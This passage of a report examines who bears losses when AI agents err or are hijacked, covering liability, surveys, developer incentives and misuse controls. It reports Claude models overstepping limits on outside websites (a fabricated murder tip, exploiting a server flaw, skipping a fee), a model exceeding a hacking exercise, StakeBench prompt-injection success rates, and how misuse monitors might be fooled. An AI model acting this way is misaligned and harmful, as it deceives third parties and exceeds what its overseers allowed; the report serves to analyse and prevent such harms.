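### Owners of websites that an agent visits

An agent can also harm people without buying anything. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models acted on outside websites in ways Anthropic hadn't intended. Nobody had tricked the models, so these were errors rather than attacks. They happened in tests and internal use, where Anthropic was both the model's developer and its deployer.

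In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the site contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out filling in forms.

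An Anthropic model sent a fake murder tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police hadn't known about it until then. They found the tip in the site's records, labelled as spam, so no detective had wasted time on it, but they called the delay "unacceptable".

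One model exploited a software flaw on a university's server, and another searched a state agency's database without paying the fee (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). The agency could bill for the unpaid fee, but the police department would have trouble putting a price on a false tip. None of these organisations had agreed to deal with Anthropic's agents.

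Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. Rijo points out that the company investigated itself and didn't publish how many incidents it found or how many runs it checked, so outsiders can't calculate an incident rate.

A separate hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, produced more serious behaviour. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet, and it ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic's general-release models have, so the rate is very weak evidence about shopping agents.

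Anthropic responded to the harm even though nobody had made it pay. It cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, briefed the White House and began changing how it trains its models. But a well-known company has a reputation to protect and staff to search its records. The police might still not know where the tip came from if a small firm's agent had sent it.

### Higher prices for other shoppers

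Shops that lose disputes over agents' purchases will try to recover the money by raising prices. Suppose agents place 5% of a shop's orders, and each of those orders costs the shop an average of $1 in disputes. The shop can cover this by charging 5 cents more on every order. People who shop for themselves then pay 95% of the dispute costs. They never dealt with the deployer, and they can't claim the 5 cents back because they don't know they paid it.

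The higher price passes the shop's loss on to its customers, so counting both the loss and the higher price would count the same dollar twice. How much the shop can pass on depends on competition. If every shop faces the same cost, prices will probably rise by most of it. If only one shop in a market accepts agents, it can't raise its prices without losing customers to its rivals, so it must bear the cost or turn agents away.

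A deployer that had to pay the $1 would probably pass it on too, but to its own users. An agent that made many mistakes would then cost more to use, giving people a reason to switch to a better one. When shops raise their prices instead, the person using the error-prone agent pays only 5 cents of the $1, so the agent looks cheaper than it is.

### One flaw in many agents

Each deployer may face only a small risk, but these risks combine differently when many agents share a flaw. StakeBench gives some idea of how widely a single attack can work. Each figure below is the share of 36 runs in which the attack succeeded.

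| Aim of the planted text | NanoBrowser with GPT-5 | BrowserUse with GPT-5 | NanoBrowser with Gemini 2.5 Flash | BrowserUse with Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias the agent with a review | 100% | 100% | 94% | 75% |
| Tamper with the user's order | 0% | 3% | 83% | 83% |
| Multiply orders with false claims about fulfilment | 0% | 67% | 36% | 14% |

The biased review worked on every model and agent program tested. The order-tampering attack worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash in both programs and hardly at all on GPT-5. Whether the third attack worked depended on the combination of model and program. A deployer can therefore share some flaws with nearly the whole market, share others with everyone who rents the same model, and have a few of its own.

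The shared fault can also lie outside the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. The same partner had built all four tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the open internet. Unsafe practices can also spread from one agent to another, as Shapira and colleagues observed.

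Suppose 1,000 deployers each have a 1% chance per year of an attack that costs $100,000. Each has an expected loss of $1,000 a year, which is too small to justify much attention. If their flaws are separate, about ten of them are attacked in a typical year, and the total loss is about $1 million. If they all share one flaw, most years have no losses, but in one year out of a hundred all 1,000 are attacked together and lose a combined $100 million.

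Sharing the flaw leaves the average loss at $1 million a year, but a simultaneous attack can do more damage than the same attacks spread over a century. If the diverted orders go to the same few shops, a shop that could survive $10,000 in chargebacks might face $1 million in a week and go bankrupt, leaving its bank and its other customers with losses. No deployer has a reason to count that damage, because its own loss is $100,000 either way.

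An attack is also more likely when many deployers share a flaw. Suppose finding a sentence that hijacks the model costs an attacker $50,000, and he can make $5,000 from each deployer. He would lose money attacking a model with one deployer, but a model with 1,000 would bring in $5 million. Each firm that picks the popular model therefore slightly raises the risk of attack for the others, even if its own agent never fails.

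The deployers would gain from looking for the flaw together. A yearly search that cost $200,000 and halved the risk would save them $500,000 a year in total, but only $500 each, so no single deployer would pay for it. If they split the cost, each would pay $200, which is less than it would save, but a deployer that refused to contribute would get the same protection for free. One benefit of running on the same model is that once somebody finds a flaw in it, the developer may be able to fix it for all of them in a single update.

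## Do firms deploying agents now spend too little on robustness?

Surveys suggest that many firms give their agents more access than the work requires, a problem that is often cheap to fix. But hardly anyone publishes what deployers spend on protecting agents or how much money deployers lose through them, so nobody can yet say how many firms underinvest or by how much.

If firms spend too little because other people bear the losses, we should expect them to skip cheap, effective protections more often when customers or merchants pay for failures than when they pay themselves. We should also expect losses to fall by more than spending rises when a rule makes deployers pay, as seems to have happened with British bank transfers.

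A firm may also fail to use a cheap protection because nobody there has noticed it is missing. This is still underinvestment, but making the firm liable would not necessarily fix it.

### What the surveys found

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, ran in January 2026. Of these, 74% agreed that AI agents often receive more access than they need, though most of them (53% of the sample) agreed only "somewhat". This figure measures agreement with a general statement, not the share of organisations that give agents too much access. Asked how often agents inherit access meant for a person or another system, 19% of respondents answered "often" and 33% "sometimes".

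In the same survey, 59% of organisations reported having rules that restrict an agent's most sensitive actions, 53% required human approval for them and 32% ran checks while the agent worked. So nearly half didn't report requiring human approval even for these actions.

Whether this is too little depends on how much a firm could lose through its agent. Suppose narrowing an agent's access takes four days of an engineer's time at $800 a day, or $3,200. If the agent pays invoices and a hijacker could steal $60,000 through the excess access, the work pays for itself when the chance of that theft over the agent's life is more than about 5%. If the agent only summarises public news, a hijacker has nothing to steal and the work is wasted. The 74% figure covers both kinds of agent, so it can't by itself show that firms spend too little.

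IBM's figures are more alarming but harder to interpret. Its *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, for which the Ponemon Institute studied 600 organisations, found that 97% of those with an AI-related security incident lacked proper AI access controls. The figure was 92% in the 2026 edition, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*.

These percentages describe only firms that had an AI incident. If 92% of other firms also lacked these controls, the figures would not suggest that the controls helped. The 2026 edition allows a rough comparison, because 40% of its whole sample used some access controls on AI models and data. If the two questions measured the same thing, firms without controls would have been nearly eight times as likely to have an AI incident as firms with them.

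That ratio is almost certainly too high. A firm that had some controls but still suffered an incident will probably call them inadequate afterwards, which pushes up the 92%. The sample also leaves out firms whose protection prevented incidents, because all 602 organisations had a security incident between March 2025 and February 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (Joos, 2026) reports that in about a fifth of the companies with AI incidents, attackers got in through a compromised software interface, a connected application or a misconfigured cloud service. A model that resists prompt injection would not have closed those routes.

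### Who pays for the surveys

Companies that sell security tools sponsor most of this research. Aembit, which sells access controls for AI agents, paid for Baron's survey and helped write the questions. It displays the 74% figure on a page with a form for readers' contact details. IBM sells security products too, and security teams use its yearly study to justify their next budget, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

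A sponsor can get a worrying result without falsifying anything, by asking about the problem its product solves. A survey on agent security will also mostly attract people who already worry about it. With 228 respondents, chance alone could move the 74% by about six points in either direction, and the wording and choice of respondents could easily move it further.

Survey figures on security incidents involving AI agents can vary widely, as two surveys that the Cloud Security Alliance published five days apart in April 2026 show. In *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), commissioned by the security company Zenity, 47% of respondents had experienced such an incident in the past year. In the other survey, conducted with the company Token Security (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), 65% had.

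Firms may also overestimate their own defences. *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access* (Alger, 2026) describes research by the security company Cequence and the analysts Enterprise Management Associates. Only a third of agents had the minimum access for their work, yet 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more than necessary. Many of these firms are wrong unless most of the other agents need all their broad permissions. A firm that doesn't know its agent has too much access hasn't weighed the risk and decided to tolerate it.

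None of these figures shows how much firms budget for robustness. Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues, writing for the consulting firm Deloitte, report that one in three financial institutions is setting money aside for AI agents, but not how much of it goes to protecting them. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports from IBM's study that 85% of breached organisations plan to spend more on security tools and governance. This fits the idea that firms spend more once they bear a loss themselves. But these firms were reacting to a breach, not to a change in who bears the losses, and they may not follow through on their plans. They may be correcting a loss forecast that was too low, or overreacting to one bad year.

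### How a quiet record can make firms careless

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on the blog Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that firms are drifting into unsafe practice without deciding to. He takes the phrase from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who used it to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Data had shown that parts eroded more in cold weather, but earlier flights had come back safely, so people kept explaining the warning away.

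Rehberger sees the same pattern in firms that use language models. A firm lets its agent take important actions based on untrustworthy text, and usually nothing bad happens. The firm then relaxes a check or skips human approval because "it worked last time". Each shortcut seems temporary, but people get used to it and forget why the check existed. Competition makes this worse, because firms gain more from being first to automate a task than from securing it properly.

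Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who recommended the essay in a post of the same name, had been worried that people might not care about prompt injection until it caused economic harm big enough to make headlines, which it had not yet done.

A record free of attacks is weak evidence of safety when attacks are rare and severe. Suppose a firm thinks its agent is equally likely to be safe or to face a 10% chance each year of a disastrous attack. After three years without one, the firm should still see a 42% chance that its agent is exposed. A firm that treats those three years as proof of safety and cancels its testing makes the mistake Rehberger describes.

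Human approval makes a deployer's loss record even harder to interpret. If users catch nine in ten bad orders before paying, a deployer that sees 100 failures a year would see 1,000 with the same agent and no approval step. A low loss rate on approved purchases therefore doesn't show that approval is unnecessary.

Rehberger cites frequent published attacks, some mistakes by agents (one wiped a production database), and vendors' warnings about their own products. This evidence shows that firms accept known weaknesses, but doing so could be sensible if the expected losses are small. Showing drift would require following the same firms over time. The 53% who required human approval in January 2026 would be a useful baseline if a later survey asked similar firms the same question.

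### Why flawed systems can work well enough

A 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *What can we learn from insecure domains?*, starts from the opposite observation, that ordinary people use cryptocurrency and computers every day without losing everything. They do so even though cryptocurrency is full of scams, one wrong click can empty an account, computers are full of malware, and clever people have good financial reasons to rob them. The post's question is why such systems "basically work fine".

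It also predicted that in two years AI agents would still fall for nearly trivial prompt injections, and that millions of people would use them to spend money anyway. Two years later, the spending prediction looks right if purchases that a person approves at the end count. The security prediction still holds for some models, such as the four that paid the fraudsters in Zscaler's test, but it was too pessimistic about the best ones.

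A reply to the post suggests that people learn which practices are fairly safe and stick to them. Having an agent buy from known shops with a capped card is one such practice. The card issuer may block an unusual payment, the cap limits the loss, and the buyer can dispute the charge.

However, these safeguards don't all reduce the total loss, because a chargeback only moves it to the shop. If shops keep absorbing the losses from disputes, agents can seem to work fine and users can be happy even while deployers spend far too little on robustness. The insecure-domains argument is therefore a good reason to expect that agents won't ruin most of their users, but a much weaker reason to think that deployers spend the right amount.

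### What agents have lost so far

Public reports from autumn 2026 contain more about blocked logins than about stolen money. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) cites an Axios report that some agents had tried to act in bank accounts independently of their users' instructions. But a person familiar with the matter said Morgan Stanley had seen no rogue agents. Richard Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, gets a daily count of the agents his firm blocks and said "it's not many".

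Larger figures measure losses to criminals who use AI, for example to write more convincing messages. The Paypers reports that organisations surveyed by Darwinium, a fraud-prevention company, lost an average of $4.5 million a year to such AI-enabled fraud. A firm can suffer these losses even if it has no agents of its own.

Both sides would expect few reported losses at this stage. Rehberger's argument is about firms that get away with unsafe practice for a while, and the LessWrong post is about systems that never fail badly enough to stop people using them. Low use may explain the lack of reported losses as well as either argument does. Sucharita Kodali, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says most consumers don't know what agents are, let alone use them.

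The two arguments predict different outcomes if agents buy much more without approval. If losses per purchase then stayed level, existing safeguards would probably be working. If deployers removed the approval step after a good year and losses jumped, Rehberger would have been right.

### Banks that keep outside agents out

Citi, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase have responded to the risk by restricting outside agents' access to customer accounts, according to an October report (Albu 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Citi still lets customers give certain services read-only access. Bank of America plans to keep its limits while it works out who is liable for payments an AI authorises, and it wants a person to approve money leaving an account.

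Choi's model predicts that firms facing severe losses deploy less AI. These banks are doing something similar, but they are restricting other companies' agents while building their own. It would be unfair to say that a bank that refuses access is ignoring the risk.

The restrictions don't stop every agent, because a customer can hand over a username and password. Axios found this explained many of the cases, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026). Banks have therefore also changed their terms so that customers bear the losses.

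*Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026) reports that under terms introduced on 24 November, Wells Fargo treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own, even when the agent goes beyond what the customer allowed. The bank says it neither monitors nor reviews the agent's transactions. Customers must withdraw an agent's authority in time, keep proof, and show it on request. Citi's new terms leave the customer with the loss even if the agent leaks the login details or is hacked. Wells Fargo and JPMorgan acknowledge that their disclaimers apply only as far as the law allows.

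Blocking an agent can prevent a loss, but these terms only determine who pays for it. They also give the bank less reason to detect the agents it fails to block, and they cost the agent's deployer nothing.

Banks have another reason to block agents. An agent could move a customer's idle cash to an account that pays more interest. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits on which they pay no interest. Paying 3% on all of it would cost them $47 billion a year. Agents wouldn't move all of it, but even a tenth would cost each bank about $1.6 billion a year on average. So the blocks are poor evidence of how much banks fear fraud. If banks still refuse outside agents once the liability question is settled, protecting these deposits will look like the better explanation.

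### Do richer firms protect themselves less?

Darwinium's survey covered 500 fraud, risk and security leaders in the United States and Britain, two-fifths of them from banks and fintechs, according to American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound*. Among banks, 52% couldn't distinguish good agent traffic from bad, compared with an average of about 40%. The survey also found that fintechs were generally better prepared than banks to stop fraud at every stage of a customer's visit.

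The gap between banks and fintechs is weak evidence that wealth makes firms careless, even though big banks can absorb far larger losses than most fintechs. Attack rates don't explain the gap, because 57% of banks and 56% of fintechs had met deepfakes several times in the past year. But differences in their systems may explain it. Banks often run separate systems for separate products, which makes fraud harder to follow, while fintechs usually built theirs for online customers from the start. The survey also measures how well a firm recognises other people's agents, not how well it protects its own, and Darwinium has a commercial interest in the results because it sells a remedy.

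By default, 48% of respondents let legitimate agents in and monitor them afterwards, while 31% block any they have not permitted. Organisations estimate that blocking legitimate bots loses them an average of $3 million in revenue a year. Assuming a 10% profit margin, that is $300,000 in profit. Whether the blocks are worth that loss depends on how much fraud they prevent, which varies from firm to firm.

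Comparisons by firm size are scarcer. Baron's respondents came from organisations of various sizes, but the report doesn't break down their answers that way. The trading app Robinhood offers one informal comparison with the big banks. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Robinhood lets customers' agents trade from separate accounts with isolated funds, spending limits and a kill switch, but leaves the risk with the customer. So a firm that has shifted the losses may still provide cheap protections, perhaps because customers wouldn't otherwise trust an agent with their savings. These features limit how much a customer can lose, but they don't make the agent harder to trick.

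Robinhood and Wells Fargo both leave the losses with the customer, but only Robinhood is known to also set these limits. This difference probably has more to do with the firms' plans than their wealth, since Robinhood is selling agent access as a feature, while Wells Fargo is trying to limit its exposure to agents it didn't choose.

Comparing how a single bank treats different agents could be a better test. Citi's new terms don't apply to its own AI agents, so Citi may bear more of the loss when its own agent fails than when an outside agent does, while its wealth is the same in both cases. If Citi checked its own agent's payments much more carefully than those of outside agents that gained access, its share of the loss would be a likely reason. The comparison would be imperfect because a bank can redesign its own agent but can only watch or block someone else's.

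## Do model developers have reason to supply what deployers do not pay for?

Most deployers rent the AI model that their agents run on. They can put filters and spending caps around it, but usually only the model developer can retrain it to ignore instructions planted in the text it reads. Such retraining protects every deployer that uses the model, while deployers that build their own filters each pay separately for much the same protection.

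But the developer usually bears little of the loss. Whether the man, the shop or the app company pays for the $400 of air filters, the developer still collects its fee. Suppose better training would cost $1 million and save 1,000 deployers and their customers $3,000 each. The training is worth doing, but the developer will do it only if it can recover at least a third of the $3 million saving, for example through higher fees, more customers or fewer lawsuits.

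### How contracts assign the risk

Developers' standard terms leave most of the risk with whoever uses the model. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic warns users of its Claude app that "Actions may not be error free or operate as you intended" and tells them not to rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy. ConductAtlas found the same warning about errors in Anthropic's terms for businesses that build on its models. OpenAI makes users of ChatGPT Wallet responsible for what agents buy on their behalf.

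A company that followed Anthropic's advice literally would have a person check every order placed through its shopping app. In the earlier example, those checks cost far more than the losses they could prevent, so the company will sensibly skip them and accept the risk.

ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability and Warranty Disclaimer* concludes that users bear all the risk of relying on Claude. But the law limits such terms. EU countries give consumers some minimum warranties that a seller can't disclaim, and British law doesn't let a company exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. These rules give much less protection to a business that rents a model and loses money.

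Leaving some of the risk with deployers makes sense. Anthropic can't know whether a customer's agent summarises news or pays invoices, so the customer is better placed to decide what the agent may access. But when the same hidden instruction can manipulate every copy of a model, the developer can probably prevent the harm at the lowest cost, and its terms give it little direct reason to do so.

### What Anthropic tells investors

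Anthropic has warned that the liability caps in its contracts might not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what its agents do. These agents can keep deep access to a customer's systems and work for days, and they might delete data or make payments that are hard to reverse. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reported on the company's prospectus, and Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* relays the main points. The Reuters report came out about a month before the 26 October date of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public.

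Anthropic lists several unsettled legal questions. One is whether the law would treat AI systems like online platforms, which American law largely shields from claims over what their users post. Another is whether an agent's actions count as a product or a service, which matters because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. It is also unclear when an agent's action binds the person or company that deployed it. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the public filing also covers this exposure.

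This uncertainty gives a developer some reason to prevent losses that its contracts assign to others. Suppose a flaw costs customers $100 million and the contracts limit the developer's share to $2 million. If there is a 20% chance that courts would set the limits aside and make the developer pay everything, its expected cost is $21.6 million. Its expected share of the loss rises from 2% to about 22%, which is still low.

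Regulators haven't removed the uncertainty. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in September that responsibility would fall on an agent's developers or the users who instruct it, and rejected the idea of agents that "break loose". But he also asked whether an innocent user should be held responsible for a result that nobody foresaw, which is roughly the situation of the man with the air filters.

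Anthropic has enough money to compensate people for ordinary fraud. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand. So if it spends too little on preventing $400 losses, the likely reason is that its contracts insulate it from them. But a catastrophe could make even a very rich developer judgment-proof. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company told investors such losses might be more than insurers could cover.

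Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company says little about the risks to everyone else. This is partly because a prospectus exists to tell shareholders how they might lose money. If an honest seller loses a sale because of a planted review and nobody traces the loss to the model, Anthropic's shareholders lose nothing, so the harm has no obvious place in the filing.

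### How developers and deployers share the gain from safety

A developer that never pays for an accident can still profit from preventing one, because deployers will pay more for a safer model. Tsoy examines how far this takes it. In the model, one developer serves several competing firms, and they act in this order:

1. The developer decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each firm bargains with the developer over its access fee.
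3. Each firm decides how much safety investment to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

Only the firms pay for accidents, through fines or damage to their reputations. A firm's accident cost per unit sold is

*b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

Here *n* is the developer's investment, including the safety the model starts with, and *k* is what the firm adds. The number *b* measures how costly accidents are to the firm, and β measures how quickly investment reduces them. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the developer's general training data suits a firm's needs less well than the firm's own data.

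Each firm wants the total level of safety at which one more dollar of investment saves it one dollar, and it adds whatever the developer hasn't supplied. Until the developer alone supplies more than that total, its investment saves the firms money, often by sparing many of them the same work, but doesn't make their agents any safer.

Competition leads firms to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals, which benefits the firm but not the industry as a whole. With five firms, moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's similarity scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, the firms' investment is, by the formulas, 53% above the level that would maximise the industry's profit.

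The firms may still invest too little, because industry profit leaves out accidents that customers pay for. Tsoy's main measure of welfare also leaves them out, but an appendix adds them. The table applies the appendix's formulas to the same five firms, assuming that enough investment could prevent nearly all the harm.

| Firms' loss share | Their safety investment, as a share of the best level for everyone |
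|---|---|
| 100% | 97% |
| 40% | 65% |
| 10% | 34% |

Competition therefore makes up for only part of the losses that deployers escape.

The developer also has to invest before it bargains. By the time it negotiates a fee, it has already spent the money, and each firm only has to offer a share of what the safer model is worth to it. Suppose better training costs $1 million and saves each of 20 firms $80,000, or $1.6 million in total. If the developer gets half the savings, it collects $800,000 and loses money, so it doesn't invest. The firms would gain by paying for the training together, but each bargains alone, and none has to pay for the benefit to the other 19.

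Tsoy concludes only that the developer may invest too little. A developer with enough customers can find it worthwhile to supply so much safety that the firms add none of their own. Rivalry among the firms then raises what each will pay for a safer model, which can outweigh the developer's partial share. Developers in Tsoy's analysis also invest more when they charge a flat subscription than when they charge by the token, because token fees make each sale more expensive and so reduce how much the firms use the AI model. Anthropic charges businesses by the token for Claude Fable 5.2.

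Another appendix covers the case where the law moves part of the accident costs from deployers to the developer. The developer's fees rise to cover those costs, and nobody's investment or profit changes. Incentives depend on how much of the harm the developer and deployers bear together, so shifting costs to customers weakens incentives more than shifting the same amount between the companies. This result assumes that the two sides bargain freely over both the fee and the deployer's safety investment, which a small app paying a published price can't do.

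Tsoy's model covers everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks. It also has no attackers who change their methods when a model improves.

### When a weak rule makes agents less safe

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never reduces total investment, although a very strict one may stop firms from using AI at all. By contrast, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a model in which a weak standard that applies only to deployers can lower safety.

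In the simplest version, a developer brings a product to some level of safety and a deployer then raises it further. Each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue. If the two split revenue equally and each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds, the formulas give these results.

| Minimum standard | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
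|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the deployer's product | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 for the developer's model and 1.00 for the deployer's product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The standard of 0.40 is lower than the safety the two companies would have reached with no rule. But the developer knows that the deployer must meet it regardless, so the developer can stop investing and leave all the work to the deployer. The developer gains a little, the deployer loses most of its profit, and the product gets worse.

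When standards bind both the developer and the deployer, both earn more. Each receives half the revenue that the other's investment adds, so they would both like a deal to invest more. Without a rule, the deployer would break that deal once the developer had spent its money. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

By contrast, firms in Tsoy's model already add whatever the developer leaves out, up to the level they want, so a standard below that level gives the developer nothing new to exploit. Tsoy attributes the difference to how Laufer and colleagues treat competition and bargaining, and to the simpler costs they assume. Real deployers can't always fill the gap as Tsoy's firms do. A spending cap works with any model, but Anthropic's coding tests showed that filters can't fully make up for a model that is easy to trick.

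### What pushes developers to do more

Reputation gives developers a reason to prevent accidents for which their contracts make someone else responsible. Anthropic warns investors that safety incidents could damage its reputation and business (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Buyers can also compare models more easily than shopping apps, because the leading developers publish attack success rates. But developers share part of their reputation with the rest of the industry. Anthropic also warns about serious incidents involving any frontier AI, even if its own models didn't cause them. A developer whose carelessness drove customers away from the whole industry would bear only part of the damage.

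A large customer can solve the problem that the 20 firms could not. If the $1 million of training would save one bank $1.5 million, the bank could pay for all of it and still come out ahead, and every small deployer on the same model would get the protection for free. Almazora reports that Anthropic is selling more to financial advisers, and firms that handle other people's savings may be demanding buyers. But what they demand will depend on their own losses. A bank has good reason to ask for an agent that resists forged invoices, and much less reason to care whether planted product reviews can steer the same model.

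Developers also use their own agents. If planted text makes an agent leak the developer's code, the developer bears much of the loss, and its improvements in response can also protect its customers. This incentive is weaker when the developer sells an agent to the public. For example, OpenAI deploys ChatGPT Wallet, but most of the money at risk belongs to users and shops.

Governments can sue developers regardless of what the developers' contracts say. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled people about safety. The case follows alleged cyberattacks rather than bad purchases, and no court has decided it. If California wins, developers will have to take into account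 some harm to people with whom they have no contract.

Competition can also work against safety. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic told investors that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position. Mowshowitz, a blogger who read the prospectus closely, thinks the company understates how much it is willing to give up for safety. A prospectus is weak evidence of what a company will spend, since it is written for people deciding whether to buy shares. Attack rates are better evidence, and the newest models follow planted instructions far less often than their predecessors did. Developers evidently have some reason to stop attacks that hurt their customers.

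### Would this be enough against severe misuse?

Severe misuse means deliberately using an AI model to cause very large-scale harm, for instance through cyberattacks or weapons. Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against it than against prompt injection, where the user is the victim and wants the model to resist the attack. A user who commits severe misuse wants the model to comply, and the victims are strangers who buy nothing from the developer.

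The level of robustness that suits a shop is also far too low to prevent a catastrophe. A shop whose orders are rarely attacked wouldn't pay much to cut attackers' success rate from 0.1% to 0.01%. But someone who could make 1,000 independent attempts at a catastrophe, each with a 0.1% chance of success, would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Robustness that developers build for paying customers may also help prevent severe misuse, but it won't necessarily do so. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted prompt injection better than its rivals. Yet in February 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both showed "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" in some computer-use tests, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). The models had knowingly supported work towards chemical weapons in small ways. Anthropic judged the overall risk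 low but not negligible.

When GPT-4 and Claude 2 were among the leading models, two AI safety researchers debated how much robustness developers would need. Aidan O'Gara argued that research on adversarial robustness could help prevent catastrophes. The models of the time would often help with dangerous requests if a user phrased them cleverly, and a decade of research had produced many defences that soon failed. A second AI model used as a monitor wouldn't solve the problem if users could trick it too.

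O'Gara also calculated the cost of human review instead. If a subscriber sends 300 messages a month and a reviewer earning $10 an hour spends 15 seconds on each, the review costs $12.50 a month, out of a $20 subscription. An automated filter that could safely discard 99% of the messages would cut this to about 13 cents. A robust monitor is therefore worth a lot of money, but only to a developer that has already decided to check for misuse.

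Ryan Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* that other safeguards on access might be enough. He expected a catastrophic project to need many requests, so a developer could catch the user before it was finished. The developer would check who its riskiest users were, monitor their requests, have people review the most suspicious cases, and ban or report anyone it caught. If a project takes 100 requests and monitoring has an independent 5% chance of catching each one, the user gets through all 100 less than 1% of the time.

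Because a trick that fools a monitor once may well fool it again, Greenblatt proposed combining several different monitors and banning people before they could learn by trial and error what works. If 200 people tried, at least one would probably succeed, so he also proposed that a developer tighten its checks or close the service once it saw several serious attempts.

Despite their disagreement, Greenblatt accepted that more robust models would help considerably, and O'Gara accepted that simple monitoring might work fairly well. Neither thought that ordinary commercial demand would solve the problem. Greenblatt suggested charging much more for the riskiest kind of access to cover the cost of the checks, but wrote that it was unclear whether developers would adopt such measures by default.

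Developers have since adopted some of them. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* describe a framework for assessing its models' potential for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage and harmful manipulation. According to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), Anthropic has also expanded Glasswing, an access programme for its powerful Mythos models, to about 150 more organisations in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. The best models are also much harder to trick than GPT-4 and Claude 2 were. These changes fit Greenblatt's view that access controls are practical, but they don't show that the controls would stop a determined group.

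His plan is also harder to carry out now that agents can work for days. An agent can turn one instruction into hundreds of steps, so a developer learns less from counting a user's requests than it did with a chatbot. It would have to monitor the agent's work as well as the user's messages.

His plan also depends on the dangerous models staying behind a developer's checks. He excluded models that anyone can download. In June 2026, Anthropic said that within 6 to 12 months many other companies might have models as capable as Mythos and might release them without similar safeguards. A developer that pays for identity checks and human review would then compete with companies that skip both, and the people it turned away could use a rival's model.

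## Which liability and insurance rules would raise investment?

Contracts and competition leave users, shops and strangers bearing much of the harm from agents. The law could shift some of it back to the companies that build and run the agents. But the user, the deployer and the model developer could each have helped prevent the air-filter order, so a rule that charges one of them the whole $400 gives the other two little reason to help prevent such orders.

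### Why the cheapest preventer isn't always the answer

Charging a loss to the least-cost avoider, the party that could prevent it most cheaply, works well when only one party can help prevent it. The rule doesn't identify a single party to charge when each can prevent a different part of the loss.

Suppose misdirected purchases through the app would cost $1 million a year. Better training would cost the developer $100,000, screening would cost the deployer $70,000, and reading the approval screen would take $60,000 worth of users' time. Each precaution halves the loss the others leave. Users are the least-cost avoiders, but the total cost is lowest with all three precautions, at $355,000: $230,000 for the precautions and $125,000 in remaining losses.

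The table shows what happens if each party considers only its own costs. It assumes that every victim claims, courts know which precautions are worthwhile, and nobody makes side deals.

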